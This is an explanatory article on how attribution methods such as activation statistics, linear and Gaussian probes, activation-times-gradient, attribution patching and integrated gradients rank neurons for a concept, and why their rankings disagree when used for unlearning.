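# Disagreement among attribution methods about which units encode a concept

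## What it means for a unit to carry a concept

An attribution method scores the parts of a trained neural network by how much each has to do with some property, fact or behaviour. The parts may be neurons, rows of a weight matrix or single weights. Researchers use the resulting rankings to explain what a network has learned, to prune it, and to change it. But the methods rely on different kinds of evidence, and they often rank different parts highest for the same concept.

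Disagreement among attribution methods matters most to people who want to remove knowledge from a model. Suppose a developer has to remove what a language model knows about a private individual. Training a new model without the relevant documents costs too much, so the developer tries unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer has the specified knowledge. One attribution method returns a few hundred neurons, and another, run on the same model with the same examples, returns a few hundred others. The top neurons on both lists react to the person's name, home town or profession, so both lists look plausible, and the developer cannot tell from them which one to use.

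In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used two methods to rank internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct model by their connection to truth and falsehood. The first used a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from the model's internal activity. The second used gradients, which measure how much a slight change in a feature would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Both methods are reasonable, but the two rankings shared only about one in eight of their top features. Whether they contradict each other depends on what each one measures.

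### Layers, neurons and value vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the activation vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives an output score, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next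 token.

Much of the work on locating knowledge looks at the feed-forward block. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed treating the block as a memory, and Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what its entries do to the output. Write $x$ for the incoming activation vector. The block's first weight matrix supplies a vector $k_i$ for each neuron, and the second supplies a vector $v_i$. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

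$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i),$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and it changes with every token. The value vector $v_i$ stays fixed after training. It is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to $m_i$.

If $e_w$ is the stored vector for token $w$, the neuron contributes $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to that token's logit, leaving aside later layers and a rescaling step. Sorting the vocabulary by $e_w\cdot v_i$ shows which words a value vector promotes. In the 12-layer GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, one value vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". Geva's team asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 such vectors. The students matched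 37 per cent of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. The value vectors do therefore carry conceptual content, but the students found no pattern that fitted most of the tokens.

Newer models use a gated version of the block, in which a neuron has two input vectors instead of one and its activation is a product of two terms (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, 2026). The neuron still has one output vector, and the block's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

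### What counts as a unit

A unit is any part of the network that researchers can score and alter separately. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, but studies differ on which vector. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, uses the word only for the coordinates $m_i$ inside the feed-forward block. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) use it for the coordinates of a whole layer's output vector.

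Inside the feed-forward block, the function $f$ acts on each coordinate separately, so Barez and colleagues treat those coordinates as meaningful to the computation. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinates in this way, so a concept there may lie along any direction.

Other studies alter weights. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) zero what they call a neuron row, which is one row of a weight matrix and produces one coordinate of that matrix's output. Zeroing a row of the first feed-forward matrix switches off one neuron, but zeroing a row of the last one stops every neuron in the block from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream. Two lists of "neurons" may therefore contain different kinds of units.

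A learned feature is a direction in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each feature has its own activation on each input, so researchers can score or subtract it much as they would a neuron.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. In practice, most studies fix the unit at the start, and when a method returns promising neurons, researchers mistake that result for evidence that neurons encode the concept.

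### What counts as a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable piece of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it, but an attribution method needs concrete examples that have the concept and others that lack it. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, label single words. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", they label two words as people and one as a place. Haider's team labels whole texts, such as news stories as world, sports, business or science. In unlearning, the labels mark what to remove. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, use 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with a tenth marked for removal.

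The examples that lack a concept define it as much as the examples that have it. Eswar's team wanted to find the rows behind refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. Scoring rows on harmful prompts alone would have picked out rows that help process any prompt, so they scored the contrast between matched harmful and benign prompts, which cancels the shared content. Two methods that use different negative examples measure different concepts under the same name, and this may fully explain some of the disagreement between their rankings.

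### Four claims in one sentence

"This unit encodes the concept" can mean at least four things, about a single unit or a set of them.

1. The concept can be read from it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from a model's final-layer activations 74 per cent of the time on trials where the model had given a wrong one.
2. The model uses it. When Tiwari and colleagues subtracted features that stood high on both of their rankings, up to 27 per cent of the model's True/False answers flipped, against 1 per cent for random features.
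3. The behaviour fails without it. Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing certain single-concept neurons made models worse at producing knowledge about that concept.
4. Altering it is enough to change the behaviour. Eswar and colleagues made models refuse requests involving hate and crime just by zeroing selected rows.

Being readable is the weakest of these. It establishes that information is encoded, meaning that someone could extract it from the units whether or not the model ever does. Information is used if altering it changes what the model outputs about the concept. Tiwari's experiment shows the difference. Subtracting features that were high on the probe's ranking but not on the gradient ranking flipped only 6 per cent of the answers, although it moved the probe's reading more than subtracting the shared features did.

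The usual test of whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which replaces the unit's value with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the output changes, the unit had some effect. If it doesn't, the unit may still have mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may have kept the behaviour going. Later components can also compensate for the loss, as they partly did for ablated attention heads in experiments cited by Hu and colleagues.

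A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without them. The example above comes close to this, but the model only gets worse and does not fail. Showing necessity is also of little use without specificity, the requirement that altering comparable random units should not have the same effect. For example, a unit on which all fluent text depends is necessary for every behaviour the model has.

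A set of units is sufficient if its alteration, or its presence, is enough by itself to produce the stated effect. Barez's team tests whether the behaviour occurs when only the set is active, while Eswar's team tests whether altering the set brings about the intended change. Eswar's team found that different attribution methods could install refusal through largely disjoint sets of rows, and did not claim that any of these sets is necessary. The developer's two lists can both be right if they are presented only as sufficient sets, but at most one can be right if each is presented as the complete set of units that carry the concept.

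### Many concepts per neuron, many neurons per concept

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. This makes concepts harder to locate.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Haider's team compared the 30 per cent of GPT-2 neurons that responded most strongly to positive film reviews with the 30 per cent that responded most strongly to negative ones, and found that the two sets shared more than 60 per cent of their neurons. Some of this overlap probably comes from neurons that respond to film reviews of any kind, which is the problem of negative examples again. The common explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using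 directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez's team still considers this a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The other obstacle is that one concept can be spread across many neurons. Sajjad's survey distinguishes "focused" neurons, which each learn a single concept alone, from "group" neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. Brains have the same arrangement. Hu's paper cites prefrontal cortex recordings from which researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons individually selective for them.

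An example with four neurons shows both obstacles. Suppose one concept lies along the direction $a=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and another along $b=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The directions are at right angles, so the network can keep the concepts fully separate even though every neuron contributes to both. If only the first concept is present and the activation vector equals $a$, the reading along $a$ is 1 and the reading along $b$ is 0. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves three quarters of the target concept in place, with a reading of 0.75 along $a$, and disturbs the other concept by moving the reading along $b$ to −0.25. Deleting all four neurons removes the target completely, but it also removes the other concept whenever that concept is present.

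Copying a concept differs from spreading it across units. If a network holds two full copies of a concept in separate places, ablating either one may change nothing, and a method that ablates units one at a time will then score both near zero.

### What removal asks of a list

Attribution methods fall into four families. Activation statistics compare a unit's activation on examples with and without the concept. Probes learn to predict the concept from many units together, and each unit's score is its weight in the probe. Gradient methods calculate how strongly an output, often a logit, would respond to a small change in the unit. Causal interventions change the unit, usually by ablation, and measure the effect on the output.

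Activation statistics and probes give evidence that a concept can be read from a unit, while gradients and interventions give evidence about whether the model uses it. Sajjad and colleagues note that a concept may be readable from a unit that has no influence on the model's predictions, and that a unit with great influence on a prediction may have learned something other than the concept.

Whichever attribution method they use, someone who wants to remove a concept will usually edit the top-k set, the k highest-scoring units. Lee and colleagues give unlearning two aims, to remove the target knowledge and to preserve the rest, and errors in the set can undermine either one. A miss is a unit that carries the concept but is not in the set, so the edit leaves it unchanged and the concept may remain. A false inclusion is a unit in the set that the concept does not need, or that other concepts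 also need, so altering it does damage elsewhere. Raising k reduces misses but adds false inclusions.

Polysemantic neurons make this trade-off worse, because both including and excluding such a neuron can be errors. In an image-generating model, *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports 7 neurons shared by "Cat" and "Cat on a Table", plus 17 that belong only to one concept and 20 that belong only to the other. Someone who wants to remove "Cat on a Table" but keep "Cat" must either leave the 7 shared neurons alone and risk missing part of the concept, or alter them and risk making the model worse at generating cats in general. Haider and colleagues found the same problem in language models. When they masked the top neurons from each of three attribution methods, the model also got worse at concepts they weren't targeting.

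Missed units are harder to notice than false inclusions. Editing a sufficient set of units may be enough to change a model's current behavior, so the output will look right even if other units still hold copies of the knowledge. Removing the knowledge requires a list that includes those units too, with few enough false inclusions that the rest of the model still works.

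## Scoring units by their activations and with probes

For both activation statistics and probes, the researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, some with the concept and some without, and records every neuron's activation on each input. An activation statistic then scores each neuron separately, while a probe scores them all together.

### Three activation statistics on six words

Suppose the concept is "name of a month" and the inputs are three months and three other words. One of the other words is "presidential", because Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues found a neuron in an English–French translation model for which the ten most strongly activating words were nine months and "presidential" (*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, 2018). The activations below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

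| Neuron | July, August, October | presidential, table, quickly | Mean difference | Intersection over union | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | **4.00** | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.67 | **0.75** | 0.64 |

Each statistic ranks a different neuron first. $P$ is the set of inputs that have the concept, $\bar P$ is the set of those that lack it, and $a_j(s)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $s$.

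The simplest score is the difference between two averages. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, named it Probeless because it needs no probe:

$$R_j=\left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P}a_j(s)-\frac{1}{|\bar P|}\sum_{s\in\bar P}a_j(s)\right|.$$

Neuron A averages 7 on the months and 3 on the other words, so it scores 4 and comes first, although nearly all of its lead comes from "July". *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a variant called MeanSelect, which can correct for this by dividing the difference between the averages by the neuron's range of activations on the concept's own examples. A then scores 4/20, or 0.2, and B scores 3/2, or 1.5, so B ranks above A. If a concept has more than two values, as grammatical case does, Probeless adds up the differences over all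 pairs of values.

Intersection over union (IoU) ignores the size of an activation once it passes a threshold $\delta$. If $F_j$ is the set of inputs on which neuron $j$ exceeds $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_j=\frac{|F_j\cap P|}{|F_j\cup P|}.$$

With the threshold at zero, C fires on the three months and on "presidential", so it scores 3/4. B fires on all six words and scores 3/6. But if each neuron has its own threshold, set so that the neuron fires on exactly three words, B scores 1 and C drops to 1/2. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used both kinds of threshold. It counted an image neuron as firing on the top 0.5 per cent of its activations, and a text neuron as firing on any activation above zero.

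IoU scores are low in practice. In Mu and Andreas's image network, the score for each neuron's best single concept averaged 0.059. One neuron's best match was "bullring", at 0.05, but a longer description that covered most kinds of sports field scored 0.17. A low score may therefore mean that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still builds on IoU.

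Average precision needs no threshold. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, sorted the inputs from the highest activation to the lowest and graded each neuron as if it were a classifier. If $\mathrm{Prec}_j(s)$ is the share of concept examples among all inputs ranked at or above $s$, then

$$\mathrm{AP}_j=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P}\mathrm{Prec}_j(s).$$

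B ranks the three months highest and scores 1. C ranks "presidential" first, so the shares at the three months are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.64. A random order scores roughly the proportion of inputs that have the concept, so 0.5 is chance level for balanced data but well above chance if only a fifth of the inputs have it. *ExpertLens* (2025) accepts a neuron as an "expert" on a concept at cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9.

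Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, scored the feed-forward neurons of Meta's Llama-3-8B by average precision, using 60 questionnaire items about five personality traits. With so few inputs and hundreds of thousands of neurons, some neurons will score well by luck, so the best ones are worth checking on new examples.

The three statistics also differ on neurons whose activation drops when the concept appears. If B's activations ran in the opposite order, from 1 on "July" to 6 on "quickly", Probeless would still give it 3, but its average precision would be only 0.38. Dalvi's team found a neuron that was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". Average precision for the past tense would miss this neuron, and so would Fan and colleagues' version of Probeless, which omits the absolute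 value.

Other quick scores of the same kind include mutual information and the F-statistic, both listed in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). The F-statistic divides the variation between the two groups of inputs by the variation within them, so the one large value in A would lower A's score.

### Linear probes and correlated neurons

The usual probe is logistic regression. It assigns each neuron a weight $w_j$ and predicts the concept with probability $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

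$$-\sum_s\log p(\text{label of }s\mid h_s)+\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The first term rewards correct predictions and the other two penalise large weights. A probe trained with only the $\lambda_1$ penalty is called an L1 or lasso probe, and one trained with only the $\lambda_2$ penalty is called an L2 or ridge probe. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties together, which is known as ElasticNet. In every case, the researcher trains the probe and then ranks the units by the absolute values of their weights.

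The penalties matter most for neurons that carry the same information. If two neurons have identical activations, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the best fit requires a sum of 1. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½, so it favors neither split. Real neurons are never quite identical, and with L1 the slightly better one tends to get all the weight. The L2 penalty is 1 for the uneven split and ½ for the even one, so the probe spreads the weight over both neurons.

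If we add a third, independent neuron with a weight of 0.7 and ignore that penalties also shrink the totals, the L1 probe gives weights of 1, 0 and 0.7, which ranks one of the twins last. The L2 probe gives ½, ½ and 0.7, which ranks both twins below the third neuron. ElasticNet falls in between because its L2 part keeps correlated neurons together and its L1 part sets the weights of weak neurons to zero.

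When two units carry the same information, both probes cause problems for someone who wants to remove a concept. The L1 probe's list leaves out one of the units, and a short list from the L2 probe may leave out both. Probeless gives the two units equal scores because it scores each one separately.

Comparing L1 and L2 rankings is a test for correlated neurons that takes little compute. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats an overlap below 50 per cent as a warning sign. It also recommends refitting the probe on at least five resampled training sets and comparing the selected neurons by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units two sets share divided by the number of distinct units across both. An average below 0.7 suggests that the ranking depends too much on which examples were in the training data.

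A probe can even give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the concept. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept signal plus some noise, and another neuron's activation is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good probe gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign, and they tie in the ranking. Probeless gives the noise neuron a score of zero, and deleting that neuron would leave the concept signal in the first neuron unchanged.

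### The Gaussian probe

One could search for the set of neurons that best predicts the concept, instead of ranking neurons by weight. The obvious method is a greedy search, which finds the best single neuron, then the best one to add to it, and so on. But an ordinary probe needs retraining for every candidate set. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that in BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, choosing the first neuron in a layer takes 768 probes and choosing the second takes another 767. Choosing fifty neurons would take more than 37,000 probes.

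Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the retraining by using a probe based on the multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions.

1. For each value $v$ of the concept, such as past or present tense, estimate the mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ of the activation vectors, so that $p(h\mid v)=\mathcal N(h;\mu_v,\Sigma_v)$.
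2. To get a probe for any subset of neurons, keep only the entries of $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ that belong to them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value.
3. Add the neuron that most increases the log-probability of the correct labels on held-out examples.
4. Repeat, and rank the neurons in the order in which they joined.

The researcher fits the distribution once and can then test any subset of neurons without refitting it. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of the 768 neurons captured a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. Two neurons largely separated English past tense from present.

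The greedy search treats redundancy much as L1 does. Once one neuron of a correlated pair is in the set, the other adds little and ranks lower. The probe also assumes bell-shaped activations. Antverg and Belinkov point out that adding an informative neuron whose activations have another shape is unlikely to improve the fit, so the search is likely to leave it out. The latent-variable probe of 2022 keeps the greedy search but trains a single set of parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

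### Why a probe's accuracy is a poor grade for a ranking

Researchers have often evaluated a ranking of neurons by training a new probe on the top ones and reporting its accuracy. Fan and colleagues did this for part-of-speech concepts in BERT, averaging over all layers, and included randomly selected neurons for comparison. They used as many negative examples as positive ones, so guessing would score 0.5.

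| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A linear probe reaches an accuracy of 0.92 with a hundred random neurons and 0.95 to 0.98 with a hundred selected ones. IoU's score of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that its ranking found the neurons for the concept, since random neurons do almost as well. The gap is wider at 30 neurons, so small sets make a better test, but the comparison still favours rankings that come from probes because the scoring also uses a linear probe. The four methods score within three or four points of one another at every size, although their lists of top neurons overlap only partly.

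Dalvi's team got a similar result for the neurons at the bottom of a ranking. Their probe predicted English parts of speech from a translation model's neurons with 93.5 per cent accuracy. When they masked all but the top tenth of the neurons, the trained probe still scored 69.8 per cent, but with only the bottom tenth it scored 15.8 per cent, which made the ranking look excellent. They then trained new probes on each of these tenths, and the scores rose to 89.1 and 80.6 per cent. The lowest-ranked neurons also held most of the information, but the original probe did not have to use them. Deleting the top tenth would therefore have left much of the part-of-speech information in the model.

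Part of this accuracy may have little to do with grammar. On the same data, a rule that gave each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6 per cent, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual tag if the activations identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for memorisation. For a part-of-speech probe, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did about as well on real tags, at 97.3, but memorised the random tags much better, at 92.8, so its selectivity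 was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on real tags.

Critics have objected to the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the control only memorises tags, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other tests found the opposite. The paper suggests this may be because the activations themselves help with the control task. If they identify the word clearly, a high control score reflects the model as well as the probe.

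A better control reproduces the shortcut that the researcher worries a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have used position as a shortcut, because activations from early in a chain of reasoning were more likely to have the property under study. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control.

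Selectivity measures the quality of a probe, so the probe's ranking of neurons has to be evaluated separately. Antverg and Belinkov found that a strong probe using randomly chosen neurons sometimes outperformed a weaker probe using its own top-ranked neurons, which shows how easily probe quality can be mistaken for ranking quality.

### Choices that change the ranking

How a method ranks units depends on the method itself and on the researcher's choice of negative examples, token position, layer, scaling and, for a probe, the strength of the regularization penalty.

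Suau and colleagues show how much the negative examples matter. For some word senses, such as "note" meaning a reminder, their negative sentences did not contain the word. For others, the negative sentences used the word in a different sense, such as a musical note. In the language model RoBERTa-Large, almost every concept in the first group had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90, but many in the second group had no good neuron. A neuron that responds to the string "note" in any sense scores well only when the negative sentences lack the word.

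A neuron has an activation on each token in a sentence. Suau's team used the highest activation, while Harada and Hamada used the one on the final token. Using the highest gives longer sentences more chances to produce a high value, which will distort the ranking if the positive examples are longer than the negative ones.

Some studies rank neurons one layer at a time, and others rank them across the whole model. Probe accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to the best layer. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

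Scaling affects the methods differently. If a neuron's activations were ten times as large, its Probeless score would also be ten times as large, an unpenalised probe would need only a tenth of the weight, and the neuron's average precision would stay the same. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs strikingly between layers, and recommend z-normalisation (subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before probing. Without it, a Probeless ranking of a whole model may mostly show which layers have large activations.

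The penalty has to be strong enough to affect the ranking but weak enough to keep the probe accurate. Dalvi's team tried a grid of values and chose 0.00001 for both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which gave 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.0 with no penalty. An L1 penalty of 0.01 alone cut accuracy to 47.7 per cent. Fan and colleagues used 0.01 for both penalties, but on other models and with two labels instead of dozens, so the same value may not have had the same effect. Accuracy rules out the extremes but leaves a range of settings that predict about equally well and rank neurons differently.

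### What these scores can establish

Activation statistics take the least compute. After one pass over the data they need only averaging or sorting, so they suit a first search through a large model. They also give similar scores to correlated copies of a neuron. Probes need training and tuning, but they can find neurons that are informative only in combination, which activation statistics can't. The Gaussian probe is useful for finding a very small set of neurons that predicts the concept. Both methods need labelled examples, so they work only for concepts that someone has already thought to label.

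Neither activation scores nor probes can show that the model uses what it encodes, because neither calculation includes the later layers. If two networks were identical up to the layer under study, but only one used a certain neuron in its later layers, that neuron would get the same score in both.

Harada and Hamada's results suggest this gap matters in practice. They took the neurons with the highest average precision for a personality trait, up to 30 per cent of those in a layer or in the whole model, and forced them to extreme values. For some traits, a probe's reading switched to the intended trait in about 80 per cent of trials. The label the model generated switched in at most about 50 per cent, and sometimes changed to an untargeted trait.

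## Scoring units by gradients and by interventions

Gradient methods and interventions score a unit by its effect on the model's output, so the score also depends on the later layers. Both need an output score, a single number $F$ that the researcher calculates from the output.

### Choosing an output score

Suppose the concept is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". If $F$ is the logit of "are" alone, units that promote verbs of any kind will score highly, although they have nothing to do with number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies subject–verb agreement using the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A unit that raises both logits equally has no effect on this difference.

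The score has to change with the concept. For refusal, Eswar and colleagues compared the logits of words that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", with the logits of words that begin helpful answers, such as "Sure". This measures only how an answer starts, and a model can start with "Unfortunately" and still help. A developer who wants to remove a private individual's home town from a model could use the logit of the real town minus the logit of another town, but units that matter only for the person's profession would score close to zero.

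Even with a logit difference, a score from a single prompt will pick out units that help the model read any sentence, so Eswar's team compared harmful prompts with matched benign ones. They calculated how strongly each neuron row promoted compliance on each kind of prompt, converted both results to percentile ranks within the layer, and subtracted the benign rank from the harmful one. A row at the 95th percentile on both therefore scored zero. Researchers can also swap activations between two matched prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", or estimate the effect of a swap.

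### Activation times gradient and attribution patching

The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_i$ is the slope of the output score with respect to $a_i$, the activation of unit $i$. If the activation changes by a small amount $d$, the output score changes by about $d\,\partial F/\partial a_i$. Zeroing the unit means a change of $d=-a_i$, so it should lower the output score by about

$$F(a)-F(a\text{ with }a_i=0)\;\approx\; a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

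The right-hand side is the activation-times-gradient score. Scoring all the units together takes only one forward pass, which gives the activations, and one backward pass, which gives the gradients. For a neuron in the last feed-forward block, with a logit as the output score, the formula reduces to $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$, the neuron's direct contribution to that logit, if we again leave out the final rescaling. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the gradient also includes every route through the later blocks.

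Attribution patching uses the same approximation, but replaces the activation with $a_i'$, its value on a contrasting prompt, instead of with zero:

$$F(a\text{ with }a_i=a_i')-F(a)\;\approx\;(a_i'-a_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.5. Activation times gradient predicts that zeroing the neuron will lower the difference by 1.5. Attribution patching predicts that replacing the activation of 3 with 1 will lower the difference by only 1, because the activation falls by 2 instead of 3. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score all units.

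Both estimates assume that the slope stays the same over the whole change. Kramár's team describes two situations in which this assumption gives an important unit a score near zero. A nonlinear function may be saturated, so that a small change in its input does not change its output, although the full change would. Or a unit may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with the two effects nearly cancelling. A small error in estimating either effect can then bring the estimated total close to zero.

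The error in attribution patching's estimates varies widely between studies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components and found a weak correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots. For one of them, GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97. For another, $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of perturbation whose measured effect was negative.

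Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the error comes from. For a single neuron, the largest part of it is

$$\tfrac12\,(a_i'-a_i)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a_i^2},$$

where the second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes. One might expect this curvature to come from the neuron's own activation function, but most of it comes from the rest of the network. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction at all. Calculating the network's curvature for one unit costs about three times as much as a backward pass, so Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the units for which the error term is large relative to the estimate. For big swaps they split the change into several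 small steps. With five steps, the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82 per cent.

Measuring some of the effects exactly is another way to improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt the errors for many units have the same sign. They exactly measured 256 neurons per layer, made up of a representative sample and the neurons with the largest estimates, then shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17 to 26 per cent lower than using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. But adding the same number to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons doesn't change their order, so a ranking by signed score benefits only from the exact measurements.

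### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path instead of using the slope at one point. The path runs from a baseline $b$, often zero, to the actual activations $a$. In practice, researchers take $m$ steps along it and calculate

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(a_i-b_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\,b+\frac km(a-b)}.$$

For example, if $F=a^2$ and $a=2$, zeroing the unit lowers $F$ by 4. Activation times gradient gives 8, because the slope at 2 is steeper than anywhere else on the path from 0 to 2. Integrated gradients gives 4.2 with 20 steps and approaches 4 as the number of steps increases.

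Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the method to look for the neurons BERT uses to recall individual facts. They had the model fill in the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __", took the probability of the correct answer as $F$, and used 20 steps from a baseline of zero. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that reappeared for most of the other wordings of the same fact, since the rest probably had more to do with the wording than the fact. On average, about four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons remained for each fact, and they called these knowledge neurons.

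Setting these knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, while zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen by their activation lowered it by about 1 per cent. The knowledge neurons clearly matter, but most of the probability remained without them, so they are probably not the only neurons that support the fact. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses a variant of this method to locate knowledge neurons.

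A neuron's score depends on which neurons are scaled along the path. Dai's formula scales one neuron at a time and holds the others fixed. The average slope multiplied by the distance is then exactly the change in $F$ from zeroing that neuron, which a single forward pass could measure directly. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) scales all the neurons of a layer together. One path then gives scores for the whole layer, and they add up to the effect of zeroing the layer, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. But each neuron's score now depends on how $F$ responds to that neuron while the others in the layer are also scaled down.

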